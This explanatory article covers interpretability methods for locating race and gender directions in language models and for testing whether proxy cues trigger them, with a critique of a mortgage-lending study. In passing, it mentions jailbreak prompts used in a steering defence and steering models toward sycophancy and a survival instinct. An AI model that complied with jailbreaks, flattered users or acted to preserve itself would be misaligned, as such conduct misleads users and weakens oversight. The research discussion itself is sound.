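# Where language models internally represent sensitive attributes, and how proxy inputs activate them

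## Sensitive attributes, proxy cues and what "the same representation" means

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, gender or nationality, on which a decision about someone should usually not depend. Companies increasingly use language models to screen job applicants and recommend credit, and the documents given to those models can reveal a sensitive attribute in several ways. For example, three versions of a loan application might list the same income, debts and house price but indicate race differently. The first has a line reading "Race: Black". The second instead gives the applicant's name as Lakisha Washington. The third has neither the line nor the name, but lists a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C. A language model, like a loan officer, can guess the applicant's race from any of the three, and researchers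 now look inside models to find out whether the three cues work the same way inside them.

The line "Race: Black" is an explicit cue because it states the attribute outright. The name and the university are proxy cues, which imply the attribute without stating it. Postcodes and dialects can also be proxy cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on several versions of one medical question. One version has an explicit cue, a note that the user is a Black male. The others have proxy cues: a note that the user's name is Tyrone, wording in African American Vernacular English, or an earlier conversation with a Black user.

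### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each layer as computing something from the list and adding the result to it. This running list is the token's residual stream, and its value at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token, such as "approve" or "deny". Researchers in this field mostly use "representation" to mean activations.

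*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that because all the layers share one stream, a direction found at one layer can be looked for at the others. The shared stream also means that whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

### Why deleting the field is not enough

The obvious way to stop a model from using race is to delete the race field, an approach called fairness through unawareness. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) writes it as a function from the other inputs X to a decision Y, without the sensitive attribute Z. Lenders sometimes have to leave such attributes out. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the US consumer finance regulator expects creditors to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race, religion or sex.

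However, X still contains Z in other forms. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) called this redundant encoding and gave the familiar example of redlining, in which lenders refused service to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismissed unawareness as ineffective for the same reason. In a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, a postcode provides much of the same information as the missing ethnicity field.

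*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, the extent to which someone could recreate a protected characteristic from a feature, from proxy use, the extent to which that feature drives the prediction. For example, a lender's model might be able to recover race from a postcode without doing so, or might recover it without this affecting the loan decision. The paper gives the example of face photographs, from which an algorithm could probably predict skin colour, though many systems trained on them may never use it to discriminate.

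Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, turns capacity into a test for one feature at a time, which is the "simple" kind. (A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the attribute together.) The test finds the range of values where the feature is most revealing and asks what share of the people there belong to the group. If the share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy. Sharma looks at the most revealing range, not at an average, because a postcode field may correlate weakly with race overall and still contain one postcode where nearly everybody is Black. The threshold depends on how common the group is:

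T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence required, measured as how many times as likely a group member is as a non-member to fall in that range. With B at 19, a group that makes up half the population needs a 95% share of the range, while a group that makes up 3% needs only 37%, about twelve times its share of the population.

Proxy cues are harder to control in free text than in a postcode field, and a CV can reveal sensitive attributes even without a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless CVs written for jobs in Singapore, choosing details that people there associate with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. Models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.925 to 0.997,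 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. The study cannot show how much the other additions would reveal about ethnicity on their own, because it removed languages last. One model's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 with all the additions to 0.130 once languages, the only additions left, were removed.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, noticed this and ran the missing test. They wrote 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney, all of which declared English and nothing else, and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine models still recovered the intended background 75.7% of the time. With blatant cues they were always right; with faint ones the rate ran from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. And yet the models' suitability scores hardly moved: Chen and Xiao put any common ethnic effect at under 0.13 points out of 100. That is a lot of capacity with no visible use. (Their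 shortlisting result says less, because most of the models shortlisted everyone.)

Some attributes also leak more than others. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found that German CVs written by language models strongly revealed gender through a small, stable set of word choices, even after gender-neutral rewriting, but revealed ethnicity only weakly.

### The matched pair

Testing whether a decision depends on a proxy requires an experiment, and the standard one predates language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the CVs White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They chose first names that Massachusetts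 birth certificates showed were much more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not readily associate with a race. CVs with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names.

No employer in that study saw the same CV under two names, but random assignment made the two sets of CVs match on average. With a language model the match can be exact, because a researcher can run the same application under one name and then another, and the first run doesn't affect the second. Two prompts that are identical except for the cue are a matched pair. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, build loan applications this way, keeping the financial details fixed and changing only the name across six combinations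 of race and gender. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name*, ran 42 prompts with each of 40 names, 100 times per combination. They note that the resulting 168,000 answers measure the effect of names, not of race.

Matched pairs can also measure a cue's effect inside a model. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's at the same layer and token gives the difference the cue made there.

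There was reason to expect names to leave such a trace. In 2019 Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, in another paper called *What's in a Name*, studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They averaged the embeddings of people's first and last names and used an algorithm to sort these averages into 12 clusters, with no information about race or gender. Six clusters were mostly White and three mostly non-White. Two held mostly women's names and one mostly men's. The race labels are a bit circular, since Romanov and colleagues inferred them from name statistics, but the clustering did not use them.

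This earlier work used word embeddings, which are the same in every context, whereas a modern model's activation for "Lakisha" depends on the layer and the preceding text. The 2019 result also compares names with other names, so it leaves open whether "Lakisha" is represented near the word "Black".

### Three claims that sound alike

When someone reports that a name and a stated race share a representation, they could mean any of these:

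1. Same layers. Both cues are detectable in the activations at the same depth in the model.
2. Same direction. Both cues push the activations the same way.
3. Same effect. An intervention built from one cue, such as adding or removing a direction, changes the model's output in the same way when the other cue is in the prompt.

A toy example shows how two cues can be detectable at the same layer but represented in different directions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and at some layer stating the race shifts it by (3, 0) while a name that suggests the race shifts it by (0, 1). A classifier trained on that layer could detect the stated race from the first number and the name from the second, so the same-layers claim holds. Directions are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between the two shifts, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of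 their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction. Here it is (3 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (3 × 1) = 0, so the shifts are perpendicular. A concept score measures how far an activation points along a given direction. If that direction came from the stated race, the score would be 3 for the explicit cue and 0 for the name. Setting the first number to zero would remove the shift from the stated race but leave the shift from the name unchanged.

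Finding two pieces of information at the same layer is weak evidence that they share a representation. The residual stream accumulates information, so two unrelated pieces that enter early will often both be readable for many layers afterwards.

Real cases tend to fall between 0 and 1. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compared stated race labels with cues such as a patient's language or country and found only partial overlap in the neurons involved. Partial overlap is hard to interpret. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance. But only 4% of the name's shift, measured by squared length, would lie along the stated-race direction.

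A cosine also doesn't settle the same-effect claim. Suppose the name now shifts the activation by (1, 2), which gives a cosine of about 0.45 with the explicit shift. If the model's approval score depends only on the first number, resetting that number cancels the influence of both cues on the loan, despite the modest cosine. If the score depends only on the second number, the same reset leaves the name's influence unchanged. The activations are identical in the two cases, so we can distinguish them only by intervening and checking the output.

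A perfect cosine can also mislead, because cosine ignores magnitude. Suppose stating the race explicitly shifts the activation by (3, 0), while the name shifts it by (0.3, 0), in the same direction but a tenth as far. Subtracting the full explicit shift as a control vector (a direction added or subtracted to change the output) cancels the effect of the stated race, but leaves the name with a shift of (−2.7, 0), in the opposite direction.

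### What else a proxy carries

When a name changes a model's activations, race is only one possible explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan recognised the same problem in how employers respond to names. They used names rather than membership of a minority organisation because they thought such affiliations "may especially convey more than race". They also checked whether employers were reacting to social class, using the education of mothers who gave their babies each name. If class explained the gap in callbacks, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more of them. The correlation was negative in all four groups of names but never significant, and with at most nine names in a group, the check could have missed a sizeable effect.

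Later surveys add evidence that names signal social class as well as race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* reports five surveys in which Americans assumed that people with names typical of Black and Hispanic Americans had less education, lower incomes and a lower class position. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal*, found that people are less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia, which are more common among highly educated Black mothers, as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. An audit that uses the names people most reliably associate with a race, as Salinas and colleagues did using Gaddis's survey work, therefore probably also uses the names with the strongest class signal. Morla and colleagues accept this and describe any gap they find as a response to everything a name signals.

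Universities are a worse proxy for race. Researchers have compared mortgage applications that mention Howard with ones that mention Brigham Young University, but these differ in religion, region and prestige as well as in the likely race of the applicant. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also cautions that when a model links a surname to an elite university, this shows a status association but not whom the model would favour in a decision.

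Dialect gives the clearest case of a proxy changing a model's answers, apparently without the model inferring the attribute. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the user's race. Two identified Black users more than 99% of the time from an explicit statement, while no model exceeded 36% from names. The third, OLMo-2, never guessed "Black" from African American Vernacular English, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of any other model. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model for its guess is not the same as reading its activations, so OLMo-2 may represent race internally without reporting it. It may equally be reacting to informal grammar. They recommend testing several cues for the same group, because a name, a postcode and a dialect each carry different additional associations, and a shift that appears with all of them is harder to attribute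 to class or grammar alone.

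## Extracting an attribute direction and scoring each layer

The difference in activations between one matched pair of prompts reflects both the cue and details specific to those prompts. Researchers therefore combine many such differences into one attribute direction per layer. They can then score any other prompt against that direction, including one that only hints at the attribute.

### From prompts to a direction

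Suppose a researcher wants a race direction for loan applications. She writes a set A of applications with the line "Race: Black" and a set B of the same applications with the line "Race: White". She runs them all through the model and records the activation at one chosen token in every layer. At each layer she then subtracts the White version's activation from the Black version's within each pair, and averages the results. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the method has the name difference in means:

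u = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

Here h is an activation at a given layer and u is that layer's direction. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) calls this the most widely used method. The formula also works on unmatched prompts, but matching cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the applicant's income.

In an invented model whose activations have only three numbers, the first applicant's activation is (5, 2, 4) with "Race: Black" and (2, 1, 2) with "Race: White", a difference of (3, 1, 2). The second applicant's activations are (2, 4, 3) and (1, 3, 1), a difference of (1, 1, 2). The mean difference is u = (2, 1, 2). Dividing u by its length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the unit direction v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

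Some researchers replace the mean with the first principal component, the line along which a set of points varies most. Vogel's *Representation Engineering* (2024), a tutorial with its own software library, fits this component to the differences at each layer and uses it as a control vector.

Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean before finding directions of variation, but here the mean is what the researcher wants. Subtracting the mean from the two differences above leaves (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so the first component is (1, 0, 0), which only captures how the two applicants' differences vary. Reversing the subtraction in a random half of the pairs avoids this problem. If the second pair is reversed, the differences become (3, 1, 2) and (−1, −1, −2), which vary along (2, 1, 2), the direction of the original mean. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary,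 so the researcher also has to check which end corresponds to which group.

### Scoring a prompt that contains only a proxy

The concept score is the projection of an activation onto the unit direction, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up:

score = h · v

A third applicant's form has no race line but lists a degree from Howard University. Its activation is (4, 1, 3), so its score is (4 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 3 = 5. The table shows this score beside those of the other prompts, including the same form with a different university.

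| Prompt | Activation | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1, "Race: Black" | (5, 2, 4) | 6.67 |
| Applicant 1, "Race: White" | (2, 1, 2) | 3.00 |
| Applicant 2, "Race: Black" | (2, 4, 3) | 4.67 |
| Applicant 2, "Race: White" | (1, 3, 1) | 2.33 |
| Applicant 3, Howard University | (4, 1, 3) | 5.00 |
| Applicant 3, another university | (3, 2, 2) | 4.00 |

Most of the score of 5 comes from the rest of the application, since the same form scores 4 without Howard. Howard therefore adds 1 point, whereas stating the race adds 3 on average. Without this comparison, the 5 would look like strong evidence that the model has registered a Black applicant, because it is higher than one of the scores for a stated "Black".

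Even the 1 point shows only that Howard moves the activation some way along the direction. As with any proxy, something other than race may cause that shift. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted directions for 1,036 concepts, such as honesty and its opposite, and warn that a large score may come from a nearby or correlated direction. A score also doesn't show whether the loan decision depends on this part of the activation.

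Steering can test that, by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

With α = −1, the Howard activation becomes (3.33, 0.67, 2.33), which scores 4, the same as the form with the other university. If the loan decision changes as well, something along this direction affects it. The steered activation still differs from the other form's activation, (3, 2, 2), because two thirds of the shift that Howard caused, measured by squared length, is perpendicular to v and remains.

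Testing for a change in output also requires a control, because pushing an activation hard in any direction can disrupt a model. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, prompts built to make a model comply with harmful requests. Steering against the directions that the jailbreaks activated cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same size cut it to 0.377, about a third of that reduction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random directions had almost no effect.

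### Choosing and pooling tokens

A prompt has hundreds of tokens, each with its own activation, so the researcher must choose which to read. This choice can greatly affect how well the extracted direction steers the model. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted directions for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B from each of four tokens in the fixed text that ends every prompt. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, directions from the first of these tokens steered the model successfully 74.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% to 12.1% for the other three. For moods, the third token worked better than the first, with success rates of 99.0% and 72.5% respectively.

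Someone who tried only the third token would have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears. Likewise, a low score at one token is poor evidence that the model has not connected a proxy, such as a university, with race.

Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token separately at each layer, taking the one that attends most strongly to the words that express the concept (attention is how a token draws information from earlier ones). This raised average success from 61.3% with the best fixed token to 78.2%.

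The kind of token also matters. Scherbakov and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B's first layers, a token's score partly reflects the word at that token, with a correlation of 0.36 near the start that falls to 0.075 at the output. By layer 22 of 36, the score tracked the preceding words instead (correlation 0.44), and punctuation marks separated concepts from their opposites more cleanly than nouns and verbs did. So an early-layer score at the word "Howard" mostly reflects that word, while a later-layer score at the full stop after it depends more on the sentence.

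The alternative to choosing one token is to pool several. Scherbakov and colleagues average over all of a story's tokens after the first 50, which suits stories about deception because the deception runs throughout. But a university appears only once in an application. If it shifts the score by 3 at five of 500 tokens, the average moves by 0.03. Averaging should also start after the cue. In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so everything before the cue has identical activations in both versions of a matched pair. Taking the highest score in the text avoids the dilution, but a longer document is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

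### Comparing scores across layers

Activations usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If an activation has a length of 10 at layer 5 and 100 at layer 30, and its component along the race direction is a tenth of that length at both layers, the raw scores are 1 and 10. A heatmap of raw scores, like those researchers have drawn for mortgage applications, could therefore make race appear to emerge in late layers even though its share of the activation's length never changed.

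Dividing the score by the activation's length gives the cosine, which removes this effect but can also hide a real difference. In the example above, the two versions of the third application score 5 and 4, but their cosines are 0.98 and 0.97 because the Howard activation is also longer. Another option is to standardise the score by subtracting the average score of some reference prompts at that layer and dividing by their spread. For matched pairs, a simpler measure is the proxy's effect divided by the stated attribute's effect at the same layer. This ratio can be compared across layers, and would be 1/3 for Howard.

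Steering has the same problem, since α = 5 might overwhelm the activations in an early layer and barely change those in a late one. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore multiply α by the typical activation length at each layer, so α = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as that layer's typical activation.

The best layer depends on the criterion used to choose it, so a statement that a model represents race "at layer 25" is incomplete without that criterion. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered its middle third, concepts came through most strongly at layer 14. Cyberey and colleagues chose layer 25 because its scores best matched the model's answers about gender. Davarmanesh and colleagues found most attention to the concept in layers 5 to 20, but steering worked best when they changed all the layers together. Among larger models, the useful layers were towards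 the front in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and towards the back in two Qwen models.

### The attribute or the words that name it

If two prompts differ only in the words "Black" and "White", the direction extracted from them could capture race, colour, or the model's tendency to repeat whichever word it has just read. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out such unwanted content with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as separate features. They kept only the features that best separated the two sets of prompts. Success at steering Llama-3.1-8B towards sycophancy rose from 16% to 26%, and towards a survival instinct from 14% to 22%. These are the best results from four settings, with 50 prompts each, so the second gain amounts to four more successful answers.

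A more direct check is to leave out one way of expressing the attribute, extract the direction from the others and score the one left out. Scherbakov and colleagues did this with languages, genres and the model that wrote the stories. They measured success as AUROC, the chance that a story about the concept outscores a story about its opposite (0.5 is guessing). The median was at least 0.993 in every test. For sensitive attributes, an equivalent test would extract race from "Race: Black", "African American applicant" and a dozen other phrasings, then score a phrasing left out of the extraction. The choice of opposite also matters, because "Black" minus "White" is a different contrast from "Black" minus no race at all and can produce a different direction.

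Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how many examples a direction needs. With eight stories on each side, their directions separated new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. But two directions for the same concept, extracted from different sets of eight, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. A study that extracts one race direction from a handful of stated labels and another from a handful of names might therefore find a cosine of 0.4 even if the model represents the two cues identically. Matched pairs should need fewer examples because they cancel much of the noise. Still, a cosine between directions from two kinds of cue is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the cosine between directions extracted from different examples of the same cue.

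### A gender direction without labels

Difference in means requires someone to decide which prompts belong in which set. Cyberey and colleagues, who later published their work as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, let the model do the sorting. They gave eight open models, ranging from 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, sentences that ChatGPT had written using gender-coded adjectives. In half of the sentences they replaced openly gendered terms with neutral ones. Each prompt asked for the gender in the sentence and ended partway through an answer, for example "The gender mentioned is", so that the next word would name one. They then computed a disparity score for each prompt:

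s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Prompts with s above 0.05 went into the female set A, those below −0.05 into the male set B, and the rest into a neutral set. The next step was to subtract the average neutral activation h₀ from every activation, because the origin of activation space need not be the neutral point, and to average what remained with s as the weight:

v_A = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s, summing over the prompts in A

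They weighted each prompt by s, so one with a nearly certain prediction (s = 0.9) counts nine times as much as one with only a slight skew (s = 0.1). They did the same for B, scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted the male vector from the female one.

This gives one candidate direction per layer. To choose among them, Cyberey and colleagues scored a separate set of prompts and counted an error wherever the concept score and s had opposite signs. They weighted each error by s², so mistaking an obviously female sentence for a male one counts far more than misclassifying an ambiguous one. They chose the layer with the lowest error, excluding the last 5% of layers.

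They also changed the steering formula. Adding αv shifts every prompt by the same amount, which makes little sense when some prompts lean female and others male. Their version first removes whatever the activation already has along the direction, where v now has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + λv

Every prompt then has a concept score of λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the component, which is a form of erasure. The bias figures in the table are the root mean square of s before and after this removal, and r is the correlation between concept scores and s.

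| Model | Bias before | r, difference in means | Bias after | r, weighted method | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
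| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted method has the higher correlation in six models and removes more bias in the same six. Some of its advantage in correlation arises because, unlike difference in means, it uses s as a weight. Bias reduction is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is sometimes large, as in Qwen-7B.

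The table measures how completely one direction controls the model's ability to name a gender. "Bias" is an imprecise name for this score, because many of the sentences state a gender, and for those a large s is correct. A model with a score of 0 could not identify a sentence about a woman as being about a woman.

Cyberey and colleagues treat r as a good indicator of how well the removal will work, but their figures across the eight models support this only weakly. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B both reach 0.98, yet removing the direction halves Llama's bias and nearly eliminates Mistral's. Llama's concept scores follow its answers almost perfectly but don't account for all of its behaviour, because it can still produce much of the gap without that direction.

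The test closest to a proxy used first names. Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what job a named person has in a given industry, using 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 neutral names. Nothing else in the prompt indicated gender. Feminine names scored positive on the gender direction, masculine names negative, and neutral names closest to zero. Removing the direction shrank the gender gaps in most of the common job titles, including "nurse" and "software engineer". So a direction extracted from one set of sentences also distinguished names by gender and affected the jobs the model gave them. However, half of those sentences indicated gender only through stereotyped traits, so the direction did not come purely from explicit cues.

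For race, they used dialect as a proxy. They showed models sentences in African American Language or White Mainstream English, asked for the speaker's most likely race given the dialect, and extracted a direction from the answers. Removing this direction from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B made the probabilities of "Black" and "White" words roughly equal. In one example, when they added the direction to Qwen-1.8B and asked it to describe a White man named Robert, it described an African American man from inner-city New York. This is only one output, but it suggests that a direction extracted from dialect can override a stated race. The direction may also simply make the model more likely to write "African American", since the activations used to extract it came from the token just before a race word, where the model predicts that word.

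### Carrying a direction to a different kind of cue

Labelled examples of sensitive attributes are often scarce, and a direction is of little use if it works only on the dataset it came from. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, compared three ways of finding one. A bias subspace needs no labelled texts. It averages the model's representations of a few words for each group and subtracts the average across all groups. A concept activation vector comes from a simple classifier trained on labelled texts. A concept bottleneck adds a layer that has to predict the attribute while the model learns another task. Schröder and colleagues applied all three methods to one summary vector per text, so they did not score individual layers.

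On short biographies, the classifier identified gender with an F1 score of 0.91 when trained on texts from the same collection, but only 0.45 when trained on other datasets. The bottleneck's score fell from 0.92 to 0.11. The bias subspaces avoid this drop because they aren't trained on a dataset, but their correlations with the true labels were usually a little lower. They did better on marginalised groups than on majority groups, while the trained methods did better on the groups that appeared most often. The subspaces also did worse on texts that mention both men and women, since the direction is a contrast between the two. Gender and religion were easier to find than race and disability. Averaging over all tokens worked better than reading a single marker token. Schröder and colleagues concluded that no method gave convincing results out of the box.

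In their most relevant experiment, Schröder and colleagues trained classifiers on texts that mention racial groups and tested them on tweets labelled as African American or "white" English. The F1 score was 0.08, and the correlations were also low. Correlations don't depend on a cut-off between groups, so a shift in the cut-off from one dataset to the other does not by itself explain the failure. They attribute it to the change from mentioning race to writing in a dialect.

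A difference in prompts may explain why this result seems to conflict with Cyberey and colleagues' success in getting a race direction from dialect. Cyberey and colleagues asked for the speaker's race, so the model had to turn the dialect into a racial label to answer. Schröder and colleagues only had the model read the tweet. A model's representation of dialect may therefore align with its representation of stated race mainly when the prompt asks about race, so the two may not align when a lender's prompt asks only about the loan.

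## Mortgage decisions: university names scored against a race direction

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran a lending version of this test, with prompts that ask about a loan and never about the applicant's race. They conclude that a university's name "activates the same layers that register explicit race cues", but their plots measure something narrower, and they never make the layer-by-layer comparison needed to support this claim. If true, the claim would answer a good part of the question about proxies, at least for race and lending.

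### The experiment

Cook and Kazinnik used five open models that were current in July 2024: Mistral v0.3 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion), Command R and Command R+. Each model played a loan officer. In the short prompt, a Black or white man walks into a bank to get a loan, and the only financial information given is his credit score. The expanded prompt is closer to a real application and lists income, loan amount, credit score, the loan as a share of the house's value, debt payments as a share of income, and race.

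Each model then had to output either an interest rate or a loan approval decision. A formal grammar blocked every other kind of answer, so no model could refuse. Because the models ran without random sampling, any difference within a matched pair comes from the cue.

To get realistic applicants, Cook and Kazinnik generated 200 fictional mortgage applications using the averages and correlations in a sample of real ones from 2019. They removed three as duplicates or implausible, leaving 197. The average applicant wants $285,000 and has a credit score of 745.

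The prompts for implied race replace the mention of race with a degree from either Howard University or Brigham Young University (BYU), a mostly white university in Utah.

### Interest rates under stated and implied race

The table gives the average gap in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A positive number means the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, pays more.

| Model | Short prompt, stated | Short prompt, implied | Expanded prompt, stated | Expanded prompt, implied |
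|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 27 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | −13 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

On expanded applications, the university always had less effect than the stated race. In Mistral, the gap was 14 basis points with stated race and 1 with the university, or about $400 and $29 a year in extra interest on the average loan. In Llama 70B, the gap was 32 basis points with stated race and 16 with the university. For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite a 2022 study of real mortgages by Popick, which found a gap of 6.5 basis points after controlling for similar financial details. Four of the five models had a larger gap than that with stated race, and three did with the universities.

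With the short prompts, the university produced a larger average gap than the plain statement of race in Mistral and Command R+, even though it only hints that an applicant is Black. This is mostly because stating the race raised the rate for some Black applicants and lowered it for others, so part of the effect cancelled out in the average, while Howard mostly raised it. If the sign of each gap is ignored, the two cues had almost identical effects, 29.2 and 29.3 basis points in Mistral and 27.8 and 27.1 in Command R+.

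Cook and Kazinnik also repeated the short prompt after telling Mistral that it was a Black, white or Latino loan officer. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the gap reversed with the officer's race. Black applicants paid 37 basis points less than white applicants under a Black officer and 31 more under a white officer, and the gap was 1 basis point under a Latino officer. When the prompt used the universities instead, Howard graduates paid more under all three, by 11 basis points under a Black officer, 21 under a white officer and 16 under a Latino officer.

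A simple formula reproduces Mistral's university gaps to within one basis point. For each officer, it adds a fixed penalty of about 16 basis points for Howard over BYU to about 15% of the stated-race gap. If the formula is right, most of Howard's effect is separate from the way stated race changes the rate. The formula also fits Command R+, with a penalty of about 5 basis points and a share of about a fifth. It fits Command R with a penalty of about 20 basis points, but only if the share is about minus a tenth, which makes Howard's penalty smallest where the stated-race gap is largest. The fit is also a weak test, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and each model has only three gaps. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mistral turns "Howard" into "Black" and then responds as it would to a stated race.

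Mistral matters most here because all the plots of model internals in the main text come from it. On expanded applications, it barely reacted to the universities. Cook and Kazinnik also estimated how its rates vary with each financial detail, and found that the confidence intervals for the Howard and BYU versions overlapped. They point out that individual applicants still got different rates, but it is unclear how many, because one table gives 21 of 197 and another gives 5.

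*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar contrast between these models with a different proxy. The study took 8,373 real mortgage applications and changed only the neighbourhood's stated relative income and percentage of minority residents. Mistral v0.3 denied almost the same share of both versions. Llama 3.1 8B had shown a gap of only 4 basis points between the universities on expanded applications, but here it denied 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications placed in mostly white areas. So a model that barely responds to one proxy can respond strongly to another. The neighbourhood also affected Mistral's explanations. When it denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority neighbourhood.

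### What the heatmaps plot

To find where the models represent race, Cook and Kazinnik wrote sentence pairs such as "A Black man was rejected for a loan" and the same sentence with "white" in place of "Black". They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's in each pair and took the first principal component of the differences as the race direction.

Cook and Kazinnik then plotted Mistral's race direction as a grid for each task. Mistral has 32 layers, and its activation at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, which they split into 32 groups of 128. Each cell shows the largest entry of the race direction in one group at one layer. For loan approvals, the large entries are almost entirely in the last few layers. For interest rates, some also appear in very early layers. In both grids, the largest entries in the last few layers are around group 16. Cook and Kazinnik take the large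 early entries to mean that Mistral reacts to race in a more basic way when it sets a rate, and the overlap around group 16 to mean that it represents race similarly in both tasks.

These grids contain no information about universities, because the direction comes from sentences containing the word "Black" or "white". Showing that Howard and BYU engage the same layers would require building a second direction from prompts that differ only in the university, plotting it the same way, and comparing the two grids. Cook and Kazinnik don't report such a comparison.

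The grids' results for stated race also call for caution. In the appendix, Cook and Kazinnik describe joining the activations of all the layers into one list before extracting the principal component. Activations usually get larger with depth, so late layers tend to have larger entries and could look important for almost any concept. The early activity for interest rates is more informative, because this growth tends to make early layers look less important.

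The direction's sign is arbitrary, but it can also change the values in the grids. If a group's entries run from −0.9 to 0.1, its largest value is 0.1, but reversing the direction makes it 0.9. Taking absolute values first would avoid this, but the description of the grids doesn't mention that step.

The hot spot at group 16 may come from unusually large activations that are unrelated to race. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few positions in a model's activations hold values thousands of times larger than is typical, whatever the text is about. In an earlier version of Mistral-7B, one of these is position 2070, which falls within group 16 (positions 2048 to 2175, counting from zero). These values tend to appear at the first token, at punctuation and at small words, and the example sentences all end in a full stop.

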